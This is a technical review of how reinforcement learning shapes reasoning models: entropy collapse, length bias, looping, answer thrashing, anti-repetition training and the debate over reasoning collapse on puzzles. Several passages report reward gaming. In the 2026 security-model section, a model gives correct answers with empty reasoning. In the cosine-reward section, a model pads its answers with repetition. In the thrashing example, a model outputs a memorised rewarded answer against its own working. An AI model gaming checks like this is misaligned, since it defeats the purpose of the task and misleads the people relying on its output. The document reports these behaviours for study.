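Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. After an early dip, entropy returned to about that level and fluctuated around it, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems kept rising. Accuracy ended higher than in an ordinary run, where it climbed sharply and then flattened. The correlation between entropy and accuracy varied widely across benchmarks, from −0.89 on a programming test to 0.63 on a test of instruction following. These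 results come from one model, but they show that accuracy can rise without a lasting drop in entropy.

Cui and colleagues' own remedies also suggest that the formula doesn't describe a fixed exchange rate between entropy and accuracy. One remedy, KL-Cov, penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance, at most 0.2% of the total. When entropy in the ordinary run had flattened out, the run with KL-Cov still had more than ten times as much. A fixed exchange rate would have made that run less accurate, but KL-Cov raised average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7B model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32B model. The ceiling therefore applies to training without such measures. Cui and colleagues say that the formula may not be universal, and they don't regard the ceiling as an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning.

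Maintaining entropy doesn't necessarily improve accuracy, though. When Cui and colleagues added an entropy bonus of fixed strength, small bonuses had little effect and a large one made entropy explode. An intermediate bonus kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy.

Changing the clipping limits can also control entropy. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit from 20% to 28%, which lets the probability of rare but useful tokens increase more. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, this change alone prevented entropy collapse. But it can also raise entropy too far. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes this opposite failure, "entropy explosion", in which randomness swamps the learning signal, and reports that the higher limit doesn't prevent a later stall in performance.

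Some of the reported entropy collapse may come from rounding. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) found that common training software rounds log probabilities to BF16, a coarse 16-bit format. Clipping depends on the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and the rounding makes this ratio slightly too large on average. Tokens therefore hit the upper limit early and the lower limit late, the reverse of what DAPO is designed to do. When Petrenko and colleagues removed the rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, entropy under DAPO rose in a setting where it had collapsed before.

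They also found that models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy, while those trained with RLOO, which makes a single pass over each fresh batch of answers, lost considerably less. Across runs, the entropy a model kept during training predicted its final accuracy better than the entropy it ended with.

The harm from entropy collapse was clearest when a model was trained on a second task. Qwen3-8B first learned contest mathematics and then AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates simulated apps. Models that had collapsed under GRPO did much worse at the second task than models that had kept their entropy, whichever task came first. A collapsed model can still answer questions, but its training stalls because its answers no longer vary enough for it to discover better ones.

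### Why wrong answers grow longer

Answers often grow longer during reinforcement learning. Many researchers have taken this as a sign that the model is learning to check and reconsider its work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another possible cause in GRPO's objective, which divides each answer's contribution by its length.

A penalty of 1 is 0.001 per token when spread over 1,000 tokens and 0.0001 when spread over 10,000. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, including the tokens where the answer first went wrong. It also reinforces each token of a right answer more when the answer is short. As a result, the model learns to write short right answers and long wrong ones.

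The bias matters for loops because they tend to be wrong and very long. Each token in a 30,000-token loop gets one thirtieth of the penalty that each token in a wrong 1,000-token answer gets.

Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in several popular open-source versions of PPO, the older method that GRPO builds on, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length.

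Longer answers are also weak evidence of new reasoning skills. DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let's check" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from it, wrote them more often, but answers containing them weren't necessarily more accurate.

*RL in Name Only* (2025) gives the same explanation for the length bias. In its experiments, a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. This supports the idea that outputs grow longer because of how training treats wrong answers.

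### Removing the bias or rewarding length directly

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, which in GRPO gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

The table shows the push on each token for four answers of different lengths, using the earlier group in which two of eight answers are right. Values can be compared only within a column.

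| Answer | Length in tokens | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 500 | +0.0035 | +0.75 |
| Right, long | 2,000 | +0.0009 | +0.75 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.0006 | −0.25 |
| Wrong, looping | 10,000 | −0.00006 | −0.25 |

In Liu and colleagues' tests, Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from getting steadily longer and maintained the model's reasoning performance. They changed little besides the objective, so this is good evidence that the division caused some of the growth.

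DAPO makes length part of the reward. Its "soft overlong punishment" applies no penalty up to a set length, then subtracts an amount that grows linearly to 1 at the hard limit. If the limit were 20,000 tokens and the penalty began at 16,000, an answer of 18,000 tokens would lose 0.5. DAPO also tests leaving truncated answers out of the update, since an unfinished answer may contain sound reasoning. That makes sense for answers that ran out of room, but it also means that answers stuck in endless loops are not penalised.

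Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, went further and used length to encourage thinking where it might help. Their reward follows half a cosine wave as the answer gets longer. If $r_0$ is the reward at zero length and $r_L$ is the reward at the limit $L$, an answer of $t$ tokens gets

$$r(t) = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{L}\right)$$

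For right answers, $r_0$ is higher than $r_L$, so a shorter solution earns more. For wrong answers, $r_L$ is higher, so a model that hasn't found the solution does better to keep working than to stop early. An answer that hits the length limit gets a separate penalty.

When an answer is wrong, this reward deliberately favours greater length, an effect that GRPO's length bias produces by accident. With enough training, the model lengthened its answers to hard problems by repeating itself, so Yeo and colleagues added a penalty for repeated sequences of tokens. Of the evidence on length, this most directly links reinforcement learning to repetition. Repeating text is an easy way to lengthen an answer, so a reward for length can teach a model to repeat.

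### Drift and collapse in 2026

More recent training runs still show these problems. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter cybersecurity model on a mixture of security, mathematics and instruction-following tasks. On tasks where the model was weak, it tended to write very long answers full of gibberish and repeated words.

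The way the program combined the answers strongly affected stability. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch, as DAPO does, often produced degenerate outputs, while GRPO's original method and Dr. GRPO were both stable. Yang and colleagues explain that long bad answers contribute more tokens to DAPO's average and so dominate the update. They suspect that DAPO needs its other features, such as the penalty for overlong answers, to prevent this.

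That explanation fits GRPO, which gives every answer equal weight regardless of length. It fits Dr. GRPO less well, because in Liu and colleagues' formula a long answer also contributes in proportion to its length. Something else, perhaps the missing division by the standard deviation, may have kept that version stable. The result also shows a drawback of correcting the length bias. Dividing by length weakens the penalty on each token of a long bad answer, but it also stops a few very long answers from dominating training.

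The same project had the opposite problem under plain GRPO, where the model learned to give correct final answers with empty or meaningless reasoning. In one example, its entire chain of thought was the word "No", whatever the prompt. The automatic check covered only the final answer, so the model got no reward for including any reasoning. Yang and colleagues fixed this by penalising missing, very short or repetitive reasoning.

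Answer length also drifted when another language model did the grading. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical, legal and financial questions. The grader, or verifier, checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward combined its verdicts. Answers could be at most 5,000 tokens long.

Before training, answers averaged about 1,900 tokens on the legal questions and 2,400 on the financial ones. By the end, both averaged about 4,900, and between 35% and 96% of answers were cut off at the length limit. This happened with every verifier. The most extreme case was a financial run with GPT-oss-120B as its verifier, where the share of truncated answers rose from 9% to 96%. That run's final score was 0.38, compared with 0.45 or 0.46 for the runs with four other verifiers, so truncation may have lowered its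 score.

These longer answers weren't necessarily repetitive. A longer answer has more chances to meet another criterion, so the growth could reflect useful detail, padding or both. Plesner and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data. They also didn't train a comparison model without GRPO's length bias, which would have shown how much the bias contributed.

One run collapsed towards very short answers instead. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on medical questions, averaged 808 tokens per answer at step 9 and about one token by step 49. Its verifier, LFM2-24B, was the least reliable of the 12 that Plesner and colleagues used, and its verdicts barely correlated with those of stronger models. The trained model scored 0.03 on the full set of medical questions, down from 0.29 before training. An unreliable reward is a plausible cause, but a larger model trained with the same verifier did not fall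 below its starting score, and the researchers did not repeat runs under controlled conditions.

### Answer thrashing

A wrong reward can also affect a model's reasoning on a single problem. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes "answer thrashing", in which the model's reasoning switches back and forth between two candidate answers. The company saw several cases during training, as it had with Claude Opus 4.5.

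The card's main example is a geometry problem that asks for the area of a triangle, $S$. The model reached the equation $-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$, which gives $S = 24$, but wrote 48. It then multiplied −12 by −2, got 24 and accepted it, but then stated that the final answer was 48. For many lines it alternated between the two values. It wrote that it kept writing 48 by accident, apologised, corrected itself and wrote 48 again. It also wrote "I think a demon has possessed me" and proposed to accept 48 and move on. Finally, it derived 24 from the equation again, then put 48 in the final answer box.

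The correct answer was 24, but the answer key for this training problem was wrong, so the model had earned a higher reward for answering 48. Anthropic often found thrashing on mislabelled problems like this one. It attributes this to the model having memorised the rewarded answer, which then competed with the answer its reasoning produced.

Two tests of the model's internal activity support this account. Anthropic built an attribution graph, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, and followed the answer 48 back to a feature that promotes writing "48". That feature was already active while the model was processing the problem statement, before it had done any working. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Applied to a token in the problem statement, the oracle described a classic geometry problem whose "standard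 answer is 48". Both tests concern this one transcript, so they explain it well but can't show that every case has the same cause.

Under GRPO, a wrong label can strongly affect training (Anthropic's own method may differ). Suppose the correct answer is 24 but the label says 48, and seven of eight attempts answer 24 while one answers 48. The attempt that matches the label gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. The update rewards every token of the matching attempt equally, so if that attempt worked out 24 several times and wavered before settling on 48, the wavering is rewarded as much as the answer.

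Thrashing can continue without the feedback that sustains a verbatim loop. Each new calculation gives 24 but the memorised answer is 48, so checking the work brings back the conflict. Penalising repeated text would do little about this, but correcting the label would remove the source of the conflict.

Anthropic doesn't give a rate for thrashing in this account. It estimates that a feature associated with panic and anxiety was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes, but the feature also appeared in many long chains of thought with no sign of distress. Another feature, associated with frustration, was active both in some thrashing cases and when the model was simply stuck, for example when its work on an integral kept reducing to $I = I$. Anthropic saw no distressed thrashing in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training.

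## Retraining models so that they stop looping

When training rewards only right answers, any effect on looping is a side effect. Developers can also train a model directly against repetition. The first attempts came before reasoning models and, like later methods, faced the difficulty that the training text has to include the model's own loops.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blamed repetition mainly on the standard training objective. It raises the probability of the correct next word but pays little attention to which word comes out on top, and greedy decoding uses only that one. Their remedy adds a penalty to the usual loss:

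$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(x_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - p(c)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for the correct word $x_t$. In the second, $C_t$ contains every earlier word in the passage except $x_t$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$, a wrongly repeated word adds 0.11 to the loss if its probability is 0.1 and 2.3 if its probability is 0.9.

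Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages by 100 words using greedy decoding. After ordinary training, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. Adding a training penalty for assigning probability to words that had already appeared lowered this only to 28.3%.

"Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training" points out that the first stage of training uses only passages of human text, so the model never trains on the repetitive text it produces itself. In a second stage, the model therefore continued a passage on its own in about half of the updates, and the loss penalised each word that belonged to a repeated phrase. After 1,500 updates, the share of duplicate phrases was 5.8%. In GPT-2, the second stage alone cut the share from 50.6% to 4.2%.

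Continuations of 100 words are too short to show what happens to loops that run for thousands of tokens. The method also treats every repeated phrase as an error, which would be a problem in mathematics. The second stage gives the model no guidance on what to write instead, because lowering one word's score raises the scores of all the others, especially those that were already likely.

### One model through four stages

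Liquid AI measured how often LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking looped after each stage of its training.

| Stage | What training favours | What it discourages | Loop rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | The next token of text that includes reasoning traces | Nothing in particular | 15.74% |
| Imitation | The next token of synthetic worked solutions | Nothing in particular | 14.98% |
| Preference training | The best of six answers | A looping answer, or the worst one if none loops | 4.32% |
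| Reinforcement learning | Answers that score well on automatic checks or with a reward model | Low-scoring answers and, early on, repeated phrases | 0.36% |

Training models to imitate worked solutions made almost no difference to looping, and in the six *Jais 3* models it raised the average rate from 8.2% to 13.8%. Worked solutions show a model what to write, but they don't include its own loops as examples to avoid.

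For preference training, the model wrote five sampled answers and one greedy answer to each prompt, and another language model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the "chosen" one. If any of the six looped, a looping answer became the "rejected" one, whatever its score. The model then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

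Here $y^+$ is the chosen answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can drift from the copy. The loss falls as the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one rises in the model compared with the copy.

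This stage accounted for about 10.7 of the 15.4 points by which looping fell. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded right answers and penalised repeated phrases, then removed most of the remaining looping. Because a loop rarely contains a final answer, the reward may have reduced looping as much as the penalty did, and the figures don't separate the two effects. They also don't show what effect reinforcement learning would have had on a model that still looped 15% of the time.

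### Training on a single token

DPO works on whole answers. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so rejecting a looping answer also counts against any sound reasoning that came before the loop. Antidoom, which Liquid AI published in July 2026, trains only on the token where the loop begins:

1. The model answers prompts chosen to provoke loops, at a low temperature.
2. A detector picks out the looping answers and finds the first token of the first repeat. This is the rejected token.
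3. The program looks up the other tokens that the model considered likely at that position, discards very short ones and symbols, and keeps up to 20 as chosen tokens.
4. It thins out the most common rejected tokens so that a few of them don't dominate the training set.
5. The model trains on that one position, with everything before it as context.

In the letter-pair trace, the rejected token would be the "so" that begins the second copy of "so the word is the two letters in order", and the chosen tokens might include "Now" or "Since".

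The fourth step protects words that are often useful. In an early checkpoint of LFM2.5-2.6B, "the" began 11.4% of about 20,000 loops, "So" 4.5%, "Alternatively" 3.2% and "Wait" 2.6%. Liquid AI warns that suppressing such words too strongly degrades reasoning.

The loss is called final token preference optimisation (FTPO). It comes from *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), which used it against phrases that models overuse across many texts, such as the name "Elara" in stories. If $z_c$ is the logit of a chosen token and $z_r$ that of the rejected one, the first part of the loss depends on the gap $\Delta_c = z_c - z_r$. In the version that *Jais 3* gives, it is

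$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} w_c \log\!\big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon - \Delta_c}\big), \qquad w_c = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon - \Delta_c}{\varepsilon},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

where $C$ is the set of chosen tokens and the target gap $\varepsilon$ is 2. A chosen token that trails the rejected one by 1 contributes 3.05 to the sum. Once it leads by 1 it contributes 0.66, and at a lead of 2 it contributes nothing, so training stops pushing.

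The second part of the loss penalises logits for moving away from their old values. The chosen and rejected logits can move by up to 0.5 without penalty, and the penalty beyond that is small. All other logits incur a larger penalty for any movement. The penalty would be 0.05 if every chosen and rejected logit moved by 1.5, and 0.9 if all the other logits moved by that amount.

Unlike ordinary DPO, FTPO focuses on one token, raises many alternatives at once, and restrains logits instead of probabilities. Raising many alternatives makes it less likely to replace one overused token with another. It restrains logits because a large shift in a few logits changes the probability of every token, and a penalty on probabilities would shift unrelated logits to compensate.

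These other differences seem to matter. Paech and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B with each method on the same single-token pairs. FTPO removed 83% to 92% of the unwanted phrases and kept writing quality within 1% of the original, while DPO removed 80% to 82% and lost 6 to 15 points of quality. However, they tested stock phrases rather than loops.

Antidoom reduced the share of looping answers from 10.2% to 1.4% in the LFM2.5-2.6B checkpoint, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. Benchmark scores rose most at low temperatures. Before the training, the LFM model had scored better at higher temperatures. Afterwards, both models did best close to greedy decoding and got worse near a temperature of 1. Higher temperatures had therefore helped these models mainly by avoiding loops.

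It is easy to train too long. Liquid AI usually stops when the chosen tokens beat the rejected ones in 35% of cases, because further training tended to damage the model and often created new loops. Even after a well-timed round, tokens it didn't cover can start loops, and Liquid AI recommends another round for those.

### Results from other developers

The figures above are Liquid AI's own, and Samuel Paech, the first author of *Antislop*, also wrote the company's post. The most extensive use of FTPO outside the company is in *Jais 3*, whose developers applied it to all six models between imitation and reinforcement learning. The average loop rate fell from 13.8% to 1.2% after FTPO, then to 0.6% after reinforcement learning, which also penalised repetition. The smallest model improved most, from 31.1% to 1.2%, and the 375B model least, from 5.4% to 1.9%.

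The effect of temperature reversed here too. Before FTPO, the 7B model looped in 18.8% of answers at a temperature of 0.1 and 7.7% at 0.6. Afterwards, the rate rose slightly with temperature but stayed between 1.1% and 1.9% at every temperature tested. FTPO also added about two points to the 7B model's average on Arabic benchmarks.

None of the test prompts appeared in training, but the same detector selected the training examples and measured the result. Lazaridis and colleagues checked that detector against human reviewers on 81 outputs, mostly lists of facts from Gemma 4 models. It missed 18 of the 44 outputs that the reviewers judged repetitive. A model can therefore have a low measured loop rate and still repeat itself in looser ways.

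The fix may also not survive further training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that extensive training on long tasks made small models prone to loops, so the developers applied FTPO to their 3.7B and 7B models. The *Jais 3* models started from the finished models from that family. After more pretraining and imitation training for Arabic, the two *Jais 3* models of those sizes looped in about 15% of answers. *K2-Horizon* and *Jais 3* come from the same institute, so they aren't two independent tests.

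Lazaridis and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B with 400 new prompts of a kind known to cause loops. By Liquid AI's detector, the number of looping outputs fell from 181 to 0 when training stopped early, and accuracy on GSM8K stayed about the same (88.2% before, 89.8% after). Training for the full pass over the data gave worse results than stopping early, with 26 looping outputs and 15.4% accuracy on GSM8K.

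The same procedure had no net effect on Gemma 4 E4B, which looped in 18 of 96 outputs both before and after. The procedure needs many examples of a model's loops to learn from, and Gemma had produced only about 2,000 usable pairs, compared with 20,000 for Qwen.

### Editing a few neurons

In their main experiments, Lazaridis and colleagues edited selected neurons without any training. They took an output in which a Gemma 4 model looped and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the loop's next token. They then silenced, amplified or reversed the output of the top candidates, generated complete answers with each edited model and kept the edit that worked best.

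In E2B, the smallest model, reversing one neuron removed all 13 loops from the 128 outputs used to choose the edit. Silencing this neuron changed the probability of the loop word by less than 0.0001 at any single position. Lazaridis and colleagues think its influence builds up over hundreds of tokens. Silencing the three neurons that contributed most still left four loops, in which the model repeated other constellation names, so other neurons could evidently have the same effect.

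The one-neuron edit did not hold up well on new outputs. Loops fell only from 6 to 4 of 96, because the edit removed five and created three. The final edits did better:

| Gemma 4 model | What the edit changes | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 of 96 | 2 of 96 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 of 96 | 6 of 96 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 of 96 | 3 of 96 |

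The evidence is strongest for E4B, where the chosen edit beat all five random edits of the same size. For the 26B model, the chosen edit was no better than random edits. The new test used only six prompts, and every loop occurred on the four that reworded prompts from the selection stage. The ranking of neurons also changed almost completely between looping outputs, even for the same prompt. The edits therefore don't locate a general "loop circuit".

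### Whether the model then makes progress

Reducing loops is useful only if the model does something better instead. Lazaridis and colleagues checked whether it did by running the two larger Gemma models, with thinking on, on the three prompts that caused the most trouble, with a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. The table sorts the 48 outputs in each row by how they ended.

| Model | Looped to the limit | Kept correcting itself to the limit | Finished |
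|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

The edits removed many of the loops, but fewer answers finished, because more of them ended in endless self-correction. For these models and prompts, the edit changed the symptom and left the stall in place. (An ordinary repetition penalty of 1.15, without any edit, raised the number of finished answers from 14 to 29 for the 26B model and from 16 to 18 for the 31B model.)

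If the models lack the facts, as Lazaridis and colleagues suspect, making a wrong episode title less likely won't supply the right one.

FTPO has a similar limit, because it makes all the plausible alternatives more likely without any information about which is correct. In Pipis and colleagues' graph task, it would teach the model to stop resetting at the root, but the model would still have to guess among five spokes. Their experiments suggest that training on solutions that try something new at each return would at least make the next guess different.

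On Qwen3.5-4B, FTPO removed repetition from all 181 looping outputs, but only 68 of them then finished. The other 113 still ran to the limit of 4,000 tokens, which is low enough that some may have been making good progress when they were cut off. Across all 400 prompts, the number of finished answers rose from 95 to 189.

Testing with a higher token limit gives a better idea of what happens on problems the model can solve. The model card *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, by jiguack, reports applying FTPO to Qwen3.5-9B and testing it on 153 MATH-500 problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The share of answers that looped fell from 57.5% to 34.0%, average length fell by almost half, and accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.9%. The trained model solved 25 problems that the original had failed and failed 3 that the original had solved. This is one person's work, and two identical training runs differed by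 6 points on an earlier test, but the accuracy gain here is more than twice that difference.

Accuracy doesn't measure all of the benefit of retraining. On 18 of the 153 problems, the original model reached the right answer and then kept rechecking it until it hit the limit. One output went through the same 228-word cycle 71 times.

jiguack also compared the training with a repetition penalty of 1.1, at a shorter limit of 8,000 tokens. The penalty left fewer loops, in 12.4% of answers against 26.8% for a trained version of the model. But it fixed 21 problems and broke 10, while training fixed 26 and broke 5.

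## Long reasoning that makes no progress

A model can stall without repeating its wording, as the edited Gemma models did when they kept correcting themselves until they hit the token limit. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a clearer example. The model was trying to evaluate an integral, $I$, by rewriting it until the same integral appeared on the right-hand side. This is a standard technique, because the resulting equation often gives the value of $I$. Here the result was

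$$I = \frac{\pi^2}{3} - 4\left(\frac{\pi^2}{12} - \frac{I}{4}\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{3} - \frac{\pi^2}{3} + I = I$$

which holds for every value of $I$ and so reveals nothing about it. The model wrote "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" and remarked that every approach "leads back to itself". This was not answer thrashing, because the model had no candidate answers to switch between.

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after the model has found the answer. In rumination, the model returns to formulations it has already examined or rejected. In underthinking, the model drops an approach before it has had a chance to work.

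### Reading the traces of DeepSeek-R1

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied the chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. They divided each chain into a definition of the problem, a first full attempt that ends in an interim answer, "reconstruction cycles" that reconsider the attempt, and a final decision. GPT-4o labelled 400 chains this way, and the researchers inspected the labels. The first attempt was usually longer than any single reconstruction cycle, but the reconstruction cycles accounted for most of the difference in length between tasks.

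One of their examples contains all three kinds of stall. The problem asks how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. R1 treated the three as a block and got 720, which is correct. It then fixed Pierre's seat, put the other two on either side of him and got 240. This counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle, and since any of the three can sit there, the total is three times 240, or 720. In the thirteenth cycle R1 got 240 again and returned to the question of which answer was correct. In the eighteenth it suggested a new formula and dropped it in the next sentence, and in the twentieth it got 480.

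Marjanović and colleagues measured rumination by counting how many five-word sequences in a chain were repeats. They also measured how varied its vocabulary was, using the entropy of its word frequencies divided by the logarithm of its length. Harder mathematics problems produced more repetition and less variety. But any text tends to score as more repetitive and less varied on these measures as it gets longer, and harder problems produce longer chains, so length alone may explain part of the trend. Both measures also depend on wording, so they would miss much of what went wrong with the integral.

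Underthinking is harder to measure, because someone has to find out whether the abandoned approach would have worked.

### When more reasoning goes with worse answers

Marjanović and colleagues also had R1 answer each 2024 AIME problem 50 times and sorted the answers to each problem into five groups by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length, reached a peak and then fell, and the average over all 30 problems followed the same pattern. They call the peak a "sweet spot". In multiplication, accuracy rose and then fell only for numbers of seven to eleven digits. R1 was always right on numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong above twelve, however long it reasoned.

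Comparing answers to the same problem rules out differences in difficulty, but it doesn't show that the extra reasoning did harm. An attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. Marjanović and colleagues suggest two explanations for long failures. In one, the model follows a wrong path and keeps trying until it gives up. In the other, it finds the right answer, wrongly rejects it while checking and ends with a different one. Extra reasoning causes the failure only in the second case. (GRPO's length bias may add to the pattern, since DeepSeek trained R1 with that method.)

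Cutting the reasoning short is a better test of overthinking. Without a limit, R1 averaged 1,388 tokens per GSM8K problem. The researchers stopped its reasoning at various token budgets and made it answer from what it had written. Removing nearly half of the tokens caused little loss of accuracy, so much of the reasoning on these easy problems was unnecessary.

In a later test of two newer models, Qwen3 reasoned much as R1 did and OpenAI's gpt-oss reasoned very differently, but both were most accurate on mathematics problems at an intermediate length of reasoning. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer. The term "inverse scaling" originally referred mostly to model size, after earlier studies found that larger models did worse on some tests of bias and truthfulness. The researchers designed the 2025 tasks so that longer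 reasoning would lower accuracy, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it does in ordinary use.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle is large enough. They used four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. Each model tried each puzzle 25 times at each size, and the main models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

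On small puzzles, models without a thinking mode did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. The reasoning grew longer as the puzzles got larger, but became shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most runs were well below the token limit. This shortening was greatest in OpenAI's o3-mini.

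Shojaee and colleagues extracted every distinct solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed while thinking and checked each one with a simulator. With one to four disks, early proposals were right more often than later ones, a pattern the researchers interpreted as overthinking. With five to seven disks, later proposals were slightly better, and with eight or more, almost none were right. The result for small puzzles is weaker than it looks because the researchers discarded repeated solutions. If the model found the right answer early and confirmed it five times, that answer would count only once, and any new answer it tried afterwards would probably be wrong.

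*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argues in reply that the design of the tests caused the collapse. Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with $N$ disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves, and Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move. The table also gives an invented example in which a model gets each move right 99% of the time.

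| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | About 0 |

A thirteen-disk solution does not fit within the token limit, but most models had collapsed before nine disks. Lawsen accepts this and argues that models stop early by choice, citing a replication in which one model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Shojaee and colleagues reply that the errors begin long before the end of the move list. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. They have since dropped puzzles with more than twelve disks.

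Two further experiments suggest that output length isn't the main problem. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models working on the Tower of Hanoi never reached the 30,000-token limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a set number of moves at a time, with each request starting from the position it had reached. Success still fell sharply at around eight disks. The number of tokens per request also fell, which is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid a long answer. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks on. In most runs they stalled, making legal moves back and forth indefinitely.

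Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is stronger. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original tests counted failure on those puzzles against the models. Shojaee and colleagues now use at most five pairs and point out that their models mostly failed with three or more, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. But Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved the solvable puzzles with a boat for two, the size used in the original three-pair tests. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. Those need nearly 200 crossings but almost no search, because two pairs can cross and one pair return, over and over. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few routes work.

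A solution can therefore be long without being hard, as is mostly the case for Hanoi. This fits the explanation that models fail because small errors accumulate. As the table shows, a constant error rate of 1% per move would look like a sudden collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with randomly relabelled disks, so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell along the curve expected from accumulating errors.

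Random sampling doesn't cause these errors. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks under greedy decoding but still solved 18.2% of those puzzles with sampling. A constant error rate can't fully explain them either, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the fifteen-disk puzzle, and nearly all of the few attempts were correct. Shojaee and colleagues found that putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Both results suggest that the models knew the method but failed to carry it out step by step. The papers still disagree about whether carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake is part of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues think it is, and exclude programs because models have probably memorised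 them.

Later models have moved the point of collapse. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) reports that every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed the fourth level of its Tower of Hanoi puzzle. On a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro passed the fourth level and none passed the fifth. The threshold differs so much between models that it doesn't look like a fixed limit on reasoning models.

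### Why it matters where a new attempt starts

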